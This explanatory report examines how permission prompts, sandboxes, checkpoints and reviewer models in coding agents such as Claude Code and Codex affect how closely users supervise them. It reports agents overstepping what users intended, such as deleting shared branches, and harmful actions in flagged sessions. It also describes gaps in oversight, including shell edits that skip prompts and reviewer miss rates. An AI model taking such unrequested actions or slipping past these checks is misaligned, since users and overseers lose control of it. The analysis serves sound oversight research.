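# Do sandboxes and checkpoints lead coding-agent users to supervise less?

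## How coding agents ask for permission and what sandboxes and checkpoints do

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can both work from a terminal or code editor on a developer's own computer, where a mistaken command can delete files or send private data to the wrong place.

A coding agent's language model only proposes actions. An ordinary program around the model carries them out, refuses them, or first shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Telling the model to be careful changes what it attempts, but Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the surrounding program enforces the permissions.

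Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with explicit approval needed for most operations. By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed a built-in default mode in which a second AI model reviewed actions in the user's place. Sandboxes, checkpoints and automated reviewers spread over roughly the same period, which is why people suspect that the safeguards led users to watch less.

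### One bug fix, four prompts

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to fix a failing date test in a JavaScript project. Claude Code is in Manual mode, so it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

The agent starts by reading files in the project, which it can view and search without approval. A built-in list of read-only commands (`ls`, `cat`, `grep` and so on) also never needs approval. To reproduce the failure, the agent then proposes `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, and the user sees a prompt with the command and a short description, "Run the test suite". In Anthropic's example, the user has four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. The second and third answers also reduce later prompts.

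The test fails because the computer lacks a package that the project lists among its dependencies. The agent proposes `npm install`, which downloads it, and a second prompt appears. This is a network request, but what the developer approves is a shell command, along with whatever connections that command happens to open. (Claude Code also has a dedicated tool for fetching web pages, whose approvals apply to a named domain.)

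With the package installed, the test still fails, this time because of a fault in the code. The agent proposes an edit to `dates.js`, which triggers a third permission prompt. Running `npm test` again triggers a fourth. The test passes, and the agent reports the finished change.

A developer who reads all four prompts sees every consequential step before it happens, but the record of approvals would be the same if the developer pressed Enter four times without reading.

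### Four ways to make the prompts go away

An allow rule is a saved setting that lets every command matching a pattern run without a prompt. When a user answers "don't ask again" for `npm test`, Claude Code saves the rule `Bash(npm test *)` to a settings file. Bash is the shell tool, and the asterisk stands for any text. The rule applies to every later session in that repository, whereas approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. With this rule in place, both test runs in the bug fix proceed without a prompt, but Claude Code still asks before the edit and the install.

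An allow rule is weak because it matches the text of a command without checking what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever is in the project's test files, which the agent may have just written. Broad patterns are worse. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows `devbox run *`. Devbox runs other commands inside a prepared environment, so the rule also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes everything in the current folder.

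A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach, and it is enforced outside the model. In Codex, the operating system enforces these limits, using the Seatbelt framework on macOS and the tools bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The limits also apply to the test runner and anything it starts. By default, Codex lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but keeps the network off. The developer therefore sees one prompt instead of four, for `npm install`, and can approve it once or, as OpenAI (2026) describes, for the rest of the session.

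Claude Code's built-in sandbox, by contrast, covers only shell commands. The file-editing tools run outside it, so the permission prompt for `dates.js` still appears when the sandbox is on. For the same reason, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the code that the user can return to. It removes none of the four prompts, but it lets the user undo some of the agent's changes afterwards. Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a message. Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cover edits made with the file tools but not changes made by shell commands.

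A reviewer model is a separate model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Codex's version, Auto-review, leaves the sandbox unchanged. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". For example, when `npm install` needs network access, Codex sends a reviewer agent the exact action proposed and a compact record of the session. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

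The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode checks more kinds of actions, because auto mode does not depend on a sandbox. Edits inside the project skip review, except those to a few protected files. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including `npm test` unless a narrow allow rule already covers it. The default policy permits installing packages that the project already declares, so this install should pass too. A broad allow rule set earlier would let commands skip review, so Claude Code suspends rules that amount to permission to run any code, such as blanket shell access, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

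A bypass mode is a setting that turns off permission prompts. Under Claude Code's `bypassPermissions`, all four actions run immediately, but a few prompts remain. For example, if Claude Code tries to delete the user's home directory, a prompt still appears in the terminal. Because the user may be away, the prompt has a two-minute countdown, after which Claude Code refuses the command and continues the session. Codex's equivalent, Full Access, removes the sandbox as well as the prompts.

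| Setting | Edit `dates.js` | Run `npm test` | Run `npm install` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | prompt | prompt | prompt |
| Manual mode with an allow rule for `npm test` | prompt | runs | prompt |
| Codex, default sandbox | runs | runs in the sandbox | prompt |
| Codex with Auto-review | runs | runs in the sandbox | reviewer model decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | runs | reviewer model decides | reviewer model decides |
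| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | runs | runs | runs |
| Codex, Full Access | runs | runs, no sandbox | runs, no sandbox |

### What the agent can do, and when it must ask

What a coding agent is able to do and when it must stop and ask are separate settings, though they are easy to confuse. Codex is the clearest example because its configuration file has a line for each. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls them the sandbox mode and the approval policy.

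There are three common sandbox modes, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* sets out:

- `read-only`: the agent can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`: the agent can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. This is the default for local work.
- `danger-full-access`: no limits on files or network.

(A newer system of permission profiles, still in beta in OpenAI's *Permissions*, has three built-in profiles along the same lines.)

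Codex has two main approval policies. With `on-request`, it works freely inside the boundary and asks when it needs to cross it, and with `never`, it doesn't ask. Codex also has a granular policy that keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the rest.

The policy `never` works with any sandbox mode and always produces zero prompts, so counting prompts doesn't show how much the agent can do. Under `read-only`, the agent can't change any files, while under `danger-full-access`, a combination called Full Access, it can change anything on the machine. Under `workspace-write`, the bug fix gets stuck at `npm install` because the network is off and the agent can't request access.

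Codex users could once combine a tight sandbox with frequent prompts. Under a policy named `untrusted`, Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set, even one that the sandbox would have contained. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, dates the policy's retirement to 20 August 2026, and Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, found five days later that Codex would not start with the old setting. Developers who want a prompt for a command inside the sandbox can still write a rule for that command, as Vaughan suggests. Otherwise, the sandbox boundary now determines when Codex asks, so adding a folder or address to the sandbox also removes the prompts for access to it.

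The product labels can be misleading about how often an agent asks for permission. OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, shows that the menu option "Ask for approval" combines the `workspace-write` and `on-request` settings with the user as reviewer. A developer who picks it won't be asked about most of the bug fix.

Claude Code also separates the two controls, but less strictly. Its permission modes determine when it asks for approval, and its sandbox limits what commands can access. By default, though, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode it can do so without approval. A stricter sandbox setting prevents these retries.

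### Four meanings of "less supervision"

Supervision could fall in at least four senses, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The simplest measure is *fewer prompts*, meaning that sessions stop less often for a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often under Auto-review than under manual approval. Vendors can collect this number easily, but it is little evidence of a change in users' behavior, because it would drop just as far if every user behaved exactly as before.

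Another is *more sessions on auto-approval*, meaning any setting under which actions run without a person approving each one. This comes closer to measuring users' choices, at least where the vendor hasn't made the choice for them by changing the default. The result can depend a good deal on the unit counted. Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review accounts for a majority of Codex desktop token usage inside OpenAI. Tokens are the small chunks of text a model processes, and one long run can use more of them than many short sessions, so the share of people or sessions using Auto-review might be quite a bit lower or higher than the share of tokens.

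Users may also supervise less by paying *less attention to each prompt*. This is probably what most people have in mind when they worry about supervision, and it is the hardest kind to observe, because logs record the user's answer but not how carefully they read the prompt. In a discussion of approval fatigue, the loss of attention to permission prompts as their number grows, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's manual prompts. That rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a careful reader would also accept most prompts if most of them were harmless, and `npm test` nearly always is. Better evidence would be the time people take to answer, or an experiment that inserts a command they ought to refuse.

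Finally, an *unattended run* is a stretch of agent work that nobody watches or approves step by step. These runs get longer when users are willing to look away for longer, or when the agent can do more before it needs to ask the user a question.

These can easily diverge. The developer who moves from Manual mode to Codex's default goes from four prompts to one, and might read that one properly because it is now unusual. All four measures also omit checking done afterwards. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode is meant for people who would rather review the agent's changes together afterwards than approve each edit. Someone who does that carefully may well know the code better than someone who clicked through every prompt.

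### The causal question

Would the same developers, doing the same tasks with the same models, supervise less with a sandbox or a checkpoint than without one? A safeguard could reduce supervision directly by removing prompts, as the sandbox did in the bug fix, or by arriving in a product with auto-approval already switched on. It could also lead users to take less care because they expect mistakes to do less harm, which is called risk compensation. Supervision could also fall without any safeguard, as users grow familiar with the tools, models improve, or people tire of the prompts. Developers with sandboxes may also supervise less because they were more relaxed about agents, or more expert, to begin with, which would be a selection effect and not a change in anyone's behaviour. Causation could also run the other way, because Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside an isolated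 environment such as a container or a virtual machine, which gives a developer who has already decided to stop watching a reason to set one up.

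## How many permission prompts a sandbox removes

Commands that stay inside a sandbox's boundary run without approval, so a developer who turns on the sandbox can see fewer permission prompts even if they trust the agent no more than before and read each prompt just as carefully.

### How a command gets through without a prompt

Claude Code has two sandbox modes, and comparing them isolates the direct effect on permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, both modes place the same limits on files and network addresses. In regular permissions mode, shell commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the sandbox doesn't remove their prompts. In auto-allow mode, a command that can run inside the sandbox runs without a prompt. The auto-allow rule therefore removes the prompts, and users can keep the sandbox's limits without turning it on.

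In auto-allow mode, Claude Code treats a proposed shell command roughly as follows:

1. If the user has written a rule denying the command, Claude Code refuses it.
2. If the command would delete the home directory or another critical path, a prompt appears.
3. Otherwise, Claude Code tries the command inside the sandbox, with no prompt.
4. If the command needs a network domain that the user hasn't allowed, a prompt appears.
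5. If the command can't work inside the sandbox at all, as with `docker`, it goes back to the usual permission checks.

In the bug fix from the previous section, both runs of `npm test` now proceed without a prompt. `npm install` still produces one, for the site that hosts the packages, and so does the edit to `dates.js`, which the sandbox doesn't cover. The developer sees two prompts instead of four. If they permanently allow the package site, the next fix of this kind will produce only one prompt.

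The sandbox removes some prompts the developer might have wanted. If the agent changes `dates.js` with a shell command instead of the editing tool, no prompt appears, even in Manual mode. Claude Code also has "ask" rules, which force a prompt for chosen commands, but in auto-allow mode they apply only to commands that fall back to the usual checks. A developer who had asked for a prompt before a particular script runs would lose it once the script can run in the sandbox. Developers who lose these prompts supervise less, and they may not know it.

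### Anthropic's figure of 84%

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports the best-known figure, an 84% drop in permission prompts after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic had noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching the product.

Anthropic doesn't say in the post whose sessions it counted, how many there were, what it compared, or whether the figure is per session, per hour or per action. If it followed the same people before and after they turned the sandbox on, the 84% could include the effect of other changes they made in the meantime, such as saving allow rules. If it compared people who used the sandbox with people who didn't, the two groups might have differed in other ways that affect how many prompts they see. The cleanest method would be to count how many actions in a past log would still prompt under the sandbox's rules, since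 the actions would be the same with and without the sandbox.

The reduction also depends on whether prompts are counted per action or per session. Suppose the sandbox removes 84% of prompts per action, and users respond by letting each session run three times as long. Prompts per session would then fall from 100 to 48, a cut of only 52%. A per-session figure combines the sandbox's direct effect with users' response to it, which a per-action figure mostly excludes.

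The share of permission prompts a sandbox removes depends on what the agent is doing. In the bug fix, the sandbox removed 50% of the prompts, because the other half were for an edit and a download. If the sandbox Anthropic measured worked as its documentation describes, an 84% cut means at least 84% of the original prompts were for shell commands that could run inside it. That seems plausible for a session full of tests and builds, especially if the user had already approved file edits for the session.

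The number of prompts removed also depends on how wide the sandbox's boundary is. A user can remove more prompts by allowing more domains, but Anthropic warns that allowing a broad one such as `github.com` can let data leak. Keeping the boundary narrow takes work. Elsewhere, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point about configuration. It also cites the 84% figure, but it takes that figure from Anthropic's own report, so the citation isn't a second measurement.

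Other vendors describe the same effect as a purpose of their products but give no percentages. *Agent Sandboxing* presents the sandbox in Cursor's code editor as a way to run commands automatically without network access, after users had been writing overly broad allow rules. Zed, another code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default, and calls approving each action by hand tedious. Docker, which sells software for running programs in isolated containers, promises "No interruptions".

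*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on how far a boundary can cut prompts. It tested ConLeash, which sits between an agent and external tools such as email and file search. When users approve an action, they also choose how far the approval extends, for example to one folder or one recipient, and later actions within that limit need no prompt. ConLeash isn't strictly a sandbox, since the operating system doesn't enforce the limit, but it removes prompts by the same logic. In a study with 16 participants, it let 41.9% of tool calls through automatically. That is well below 84%, perhaps because the tasks were separate exercises and participants had to build up their permissions as they went.

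Li and colleagues also collected 50 real sessions from six developers and marked every tool call that crossed a boundary. They found 291 crossings in 1,435 calls, or about one in five. OpenAI's figure for Codex is closer to one in fourteen.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, which they label as illustrative. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 needed to go outside it, and each would have interrupted the user if a person had been the approver.

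Under Auto-review, the reviewer model handled these 720 requests instead, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240, which is consistent with the claim that Codex stops "roughly 200x" less often under Auto-review.

OpenAI leaves the sandbox unchanged under Auto-review, so the sandbox accounts for none of that 240-fold fall. The count of 720 already excludes the prompts that the sandbox removed.

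| Arrangement | Stops for the user per 10,000 actions | What removed the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox, user approves | not reported | nothing yet |
| Sandbox, user approves at the edge | 720 | the sandbox |
| Sandbox, reviewer model approves at the edge | 3 | the reviewer model |
| Full Access | 0 | the user's choice of setting |

To work out the sandbox's own effect, we need the number missing from the first row, which is how many actions would have needed approval without a sandbox. Many of the 92.8% of actions that stayed inside the sandbox, such as reading project files, would probably never have prompted anyway, so that percentage probably overstates the reduction in prompts. If 4,500 of the 10,000 actions would have needed approval without a sandbox, the fall to 720 is 84%, the same as Anthropic's figure. If only 2,000 would have, it is 64%. The two companies' numbers are compatible,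 but neither confirms the other.

The factor of 240 is also rather fragile. It rests on three stops, and with five it would be 144. The 720 counts requests that would have reached a person, but some users have already written rules that let such requests through. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority who allow every command beginning with `python`. They caution that the ratios depend on the use case, environment and sandbox configuration.

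The 9,280 actions may matter more for supervision than either of the smaller groups. Nobody approves them, and the reviewer model doesn't check them, because Codex sends it only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The agent can still break things inside the project folder, and the user finds out by looking at the result.

### Do the remaining prompts get more care?

Whether people read the few remaining prompts more carefully depends on how much total attention they still give to prompts. If 100 prompts become 16 and the user's total attention stays the same, each prompt gets about six times as much. But someone who turns on a sandbox to avoid interruptions probably wants to spend less attention in total. If the total also falls by 84%, each prompt gets the same attention as before.

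The closest thing to a measurement is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

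If answering prompts wears people down, a sandbox should help. With 84% fewer prompts, a user would reach the fiftieth only after about 310 actions that would have triggered a prompt without the sandbox. But keeping users at their early-session rate would only raise the share of dangerous commands they catch from 5% to 17%, so they would still miss most of them. It also isn't certain that the prompts cause the decline, because people who have answered 50 prompts have also been working for longer. Anthropic reports no comparison between testers with a sandbox and testers without one.

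A sandbox removes permission prompts for tests and builds but keeps those for reaching the network or running something outside the boundary. These requests are riskier on average, so a prompt becomes a better sign that something needs checking. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of permission prompts, which is some evidence that people push back more on weightier questions. But users often reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they would spot a malicious download.

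In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. Access to the internet, external services and connected tools had the highest share, with 36% saying they often approve it that way. Reading passwords and other sensitive files had the lowest, at 21%. The survey didn't single out sandbox users, and people may misjudge their own habits. Still, the actions these developers say they most often approve without close review include network access, which is one of the main things a sandboxed agent has to ask about.

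The ConLeash study came closer to testing the idea directly. Participants rated how well informed they felt their consent was, and the median was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 4 with ordinary prompts. Four of the six tasks in the comparison included an action that went beyond what the user had approved. Li and colleagues report ratings and permission choices, but they don't report how often participants refused those actions under each system.

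No one appears to have measured and published how carefully people answer prompts with and without a sandbox. Researchers could adapt Anthropic's planted-command experiment to do this by randomly assigning testers to work with no sandbox, a sandbox in regular permissions mode, or a sandbox in auto-allow mode. The first two groups would see nearly the same prompts, so if the second group caught a smaller share of the planted commands, that would suggest that feeling protected had made people careless. A difference between the second and third groups would come from the third group having fewer prompts to read.

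### Supervision given up by choice

A drop in permission prompts doesn't show whether a developer has chosen to supervise less. Two developers could turn on auto-allow mode and both see 84% fewer prompts, even if one follows the terminal output, ready to stop the agent, and the other starts the agent and goes to lunch.

Vendors clearly want users to choose to supervise somewhat less. Docker invites users to give the agent direction, step away, and come back to finished work. In its containment post, Anthropic writes that "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and it offers a ready-made container setup so that Claude Code can run unattended. These recommendations aren't evidence of what users did, but they make it likely that a drop in prompts and a choice to supervise less will occur together.

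In the ConLeash study, participants gave a standing "Always Allow" permission in 46.3% of their decisions when it had a boundary, compared with 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. The boundary seems to have made them more willing to give up future prompts. But ConLeash also offered several versions of "Always Allow" with different widths, and having more of these options might have raised the share by itself. Granting a permission also doesn't mean that someone stopped watching the agent.

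Longer unattended runs would be better evidence, but the time between stops can also rise without the user deciding anything. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex would stop for a person about once every 14 actions with manual approval and about once every 3,300 with Auto-review, even if the user read every line of output. To detect a choice to supervise less, a study would need to follow the same users before and after they got the sandbox and check whether they interrupted the agent less, gave it larger tasks, ran more agents at once or left the session unwatched. Neither Anthropic nor Trębacz and colleagues report such a comparison alongside their prompt counts.

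## Products that approve actions automatically once a safeguard is in place

Approval prompts can also disappear because a vendor combines a safeguard and auto-approval in one setting. A developer who updates an editor or installs a sandbox may then supervise less without deciding to.

### Sandboxes that start with the prompts off

Cursor's editor used to rely on an allowlist (a set of allow rules) to decide which commands could run without a prompt. In version 2.0 on macOS, it runs commands automatically inside a sandbox when the "Run in Sandbox" setting is on. Users on the individual plans (Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra) got the change first, while Team and Enterprise users kept the old behaviour. Sandboxed commands can read the computer's files and write to the open project, but they can't use the network, and the agent needs approval to go beyond those limits. Anyone who wants to approve every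 action has to choose "Ask Every Time".

Turning on automatic approval can change the effect of an existing setting. In a forum post titled *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a Cursor user reports that commands ran without prompts despite an empty allowlist, which one would expect to require a prompt for every command. The allowlist still appeared on screen directly below the sandbox setting.

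Other vendors let users decide separately whether to turn on a sandbox and whether to give up approval prompts. Anthropic's documentation describes a setup panel for Claude Code's sandbox, with a tab for choosing between auto-allow and regular permissions. The data company Snowflake offers the same two modes for its coding agent. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the regular prompts stay on unless the user explicitly sets auto-allow. A count of Snowflake users on auto-allow would therefore mostly measure decisions that users or their teams had made.

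Anthropic's ready-made container setup is also designed to let the agent run in isolation without supervision. Developers have to find it and set it up, whereas Cursor's users only had to update their editor. Most people who set up the container have probably already decided to stop approving each step.

Docker turns on auto-approval by default in its sandboxes. Its product page, *Sandboxes*, explains, "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". The command `sbx run claude` starts Claude Code in bypass mode inside a small virtual machine. For Google's Gemini agent, Docker turns off the approval prompts and also disables Gemini's own sandbox, since the virtual machine already isolates the agent.

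The isolation is fairly strong. Each virtual machine has its own kernel (the core of an operating system), and the developer's real passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. This protects the computer but doesn't ensure that the agent is fixing the right bug. Docker leaves that check until the end, when the user returns to an open pull request (a proposed change for someone to review). In its March 2026 announcement, Docker argues that a user who approves each action has become "the bottleneck".

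Docker cites a figure that developers who use agents merge roughly 60% more pull requests, and says such gains come only when agents run autonomously. The figure isn't based on a comparison between agents that ask for permission and agents that don't, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on turning off permission prompts.

### Gemini CLI and VS Code

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, asks before each tool call and runs without a sandbox by default, according to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. Starting it with `--yolo`, its bypass mode, turns on automatic approval and, by default, a sandbox. But turning on only the sandbox doesn't change the approval mode.

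If Gemini CLI's logs showed that most people with a sandbox had also stopped approving actions manually, that would not prove that sandboxes had made them careless. The same pattern would appear if they had all first decided to skip the prompts and then received the sandbox automatically.

In June 2026, Google stopped serving individual accounts through Gemini CLI and directed their users to its Antigravity products, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. A Google tutorial, *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, shows a settings screen with the sandbox off and tool permission set to "request-review", so Antigravity's terminal agent appears to ask for approval and run without a sandbox by default.

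In January 2026, Microsoft added an experimental sandbox for agents' terminal commands to its code editor, VS Code. Users had to turn it on, and commands then ran without the standard confirmation dialog. Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) explains that the dialog is skipped because the commands "operate in a controlled environment". The sandbox blocked all network access by default.

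A month later, Microsoft added `/yolo`, a chat command that turns off every confirmation prompt. Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) warns about the command and recommends considering the sandbox for additional protection. Within two releases, Microsoft had offered the sandbox both as a reason to skip prompts and as a precaution for people who were skipping them anyway.

By November 2026, VS Code had three permission levels: Manual, which is the default; Assisted, in which a reviewer model judges each action; and Allow all. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes sandboxing as independent of these levels, but they interact in practice. In sessions that use Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, VS Code can approve a sandboxed command before it applies the user's rules. A developer who wrote a rule requiring approval for `npm install` might therefore never be asked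 to approve it when the command is sandboxed.

Copilot's sandbox is also more open than the one Microsoft introduced in January. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says that Copilot's sandbox allows outbound network access by default. The January sandbox blocked network access, which was part of the reason it was reasonable to skip the confirmation dialog. With Copilot's defaults, a command may run without a prompt and still reach the internet.

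VS Code also has an Agents window, where a developer can give an agent its own worktree, a second working copy of a project made with the version-control program Git. These sessions always use Allow all, so the developer gets no approval prompts. A worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the files the developer is working on, but Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* warns that it doesn't limit the agent's access to the machine or to external services. Someone might choose a worktree only to run two tasks side by side and lose the prompts as a result, with no protection beyond separate files unless they also turn on the sandbox.

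Among these products, Codex comes closest to basing an agent's autonomy on whether its changes can be undone. In March 2026, OpenAI described how Codex checks at launch whether a folder is under version control, which lets the developer return to earlier saved versions of the code. If so, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there without asking; otherwise, it recommends read-only access. Developers can choose differently, but those who accept the recommendation will see fewer prompts in folders where mistakes are easier to undo.

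### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

A vendor can also turn off most prompts by making a reviewer model the default. Anthropic has done this with auto mode. Anthropic describes three routes an action can take:

1. **Safe tools and narrow rules.** Claude Code has a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, and these run at once. So do actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules.
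2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without review, because the developer can inspect them afterwards through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

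Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

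Much of the classifier's work is determining what the user has agreed to. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic doesn't want those to lead it to a bad decision. If a developer writes "clean up old branches" and Claude tries to delete branches from the team's shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, since the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

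In Manual mode, the developer would have settled the question by answering a prompt. In auto mode, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path, and often continues working without the developer. If Claude needs permission, it may ask the developer directly. Otherwise, manual approval returns only after repeated blocks. If the agent has no interface for asking anyone, Claude Code ends the process instead.

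Auto mode is stricter than Manual mode in one respect. By August 2026, Anthropic had designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### When reviewer models became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option for people who might otherwise use bypass mode, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls it a safer alternative to skipping permissions. Less than five months after its introduction, auto mode was the default for most paying individuals and teams.

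| Date in 2026 | Change | Who it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | research preview, opt-in | Team plan |
| 10 July | general availability | all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | default for new Claude Code sessions | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| late October | default for new sessions in most Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |

Enterprise customers, and those who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in to auto mode after 14 August. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. On 22 October, it wrote that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before that change, so Enterprise customers had not yet been switched. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced the switch since then.

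After the August change, Claude Code showed a notice to users who had never set a default mode and started their new sessions in auto mode. Users who had set a different default might see a one-time question about switching, and a pinned default stayed in place. Because Claude Code had previously asked for approval by default, the automatic switch mainly removed prompts for people who were still getting them. Anthropic had first offered auto mode for people who had made bypass mode their default, but they could keep that default.

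On 7 August, the day of the announcement, Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on these plans for the extra tokens that the classifier uses. Part of any later increase in auto mode use could therefore come from people who had avoided it because of the cost.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have followed with Codex. OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April 2026 as a new mode that users could choose. The following month, Vaughan (2026) found in *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* that the setting for who reviews approvals was `user` by default, and that a developer had to change it to `auto_review`. By August, Codex also had a command-line flag for this, `--approve-for-me`. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Vaughan (2026) recommends it as the correct default for unattended runs, but the developer still has to type the flag.

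Microsoft's November documentation lists Codex's Auto-Review preset separately from Default Permissions, under which Codex asks before using the internet or going outside the project. So by default, the developer still reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI notes that Auto-review has no effect under the `never` approval policy, because there are no requests to review. In August, OpenAI retired the more cautious `untrusted` policy, which asked before most commands.

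### The case for replacing the prompt

Vendors justify these defaults by arguing that approval prompts were already a weak check. Cursor attributes the weakness to overly broad allow rules and presents the sandbox as a way to keep the same level of security with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic has the most data behind its argument. In its planted-command experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. If approval prompts stop very few dangerous commands, removing them reduces safety very little, and replacing them with a classifier that blocks more is an improvement even without a person watching.

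Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

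This comparison is limited because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because people give auto mode longer tasks. Manual approval would then have 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 and auto mode would have 7.2, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so its users may have differed from people who approved actions by hand.

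Even if the vendors are right about safety, a sandbox doesn't do everything an approval prompt does. For example, it lets an agent rewrite the wrong function inside the project. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* gives approval fatigue as a reason for sandboxing, but treats the sandbox as an addition to approval checks, not a replacement.

A reviewer model is closer to a full substitute for human approval because it tries to judge whether the user wanted the action, but how good a substitute it is depends on how carefully the person was reviewing. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Under the August default, someone who had read every prompt and never needed to change the mode moved to auto mode along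 with someone who had approved everything by reflex.

### What usage figures measure after a default changes

When a vendor makes auto-approval the default, a rise in its use doesn't by itself show that users trust their agents more. Suppose that of 100 users, 20 have chosen auto-approval, 15 have chosen manual prompts and 65 have never touched the setting. The day after the vendor makes auto-approval the default, 85 of them will be using it, even though no one's attitude has changed.

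The 65 users can still get the prompts back within seconds, since Shift+Tab changes the mode in Claude Code's terminal interface. But staying with the default is weak evidence of trust, because some users won't have noticed the change and others won't have bothered to reverse it. The choices of users who turned auto mode on between March and August, or off afterwards, are more informative because they went against the default.

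The health company Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees, and Anthropic uses it as the default for its own staff, so high usage at either company would partly reflect the employer's choice. Anthropic also found that Team and Enterprise adopters who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but the most active developers may have been the first to turn it on.

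Users don't always know why an automatic reviewer is running. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, someone viewing Codex usage analytics asks on OpenAI's forum what triggers the reviews and whether it's possible to disable them. A colleague may have turned on Auto-review, or the poster may have selected it from a menu and forgotten. Either way, a high review count wouldn't mean that this person had decided to delegate approvals.

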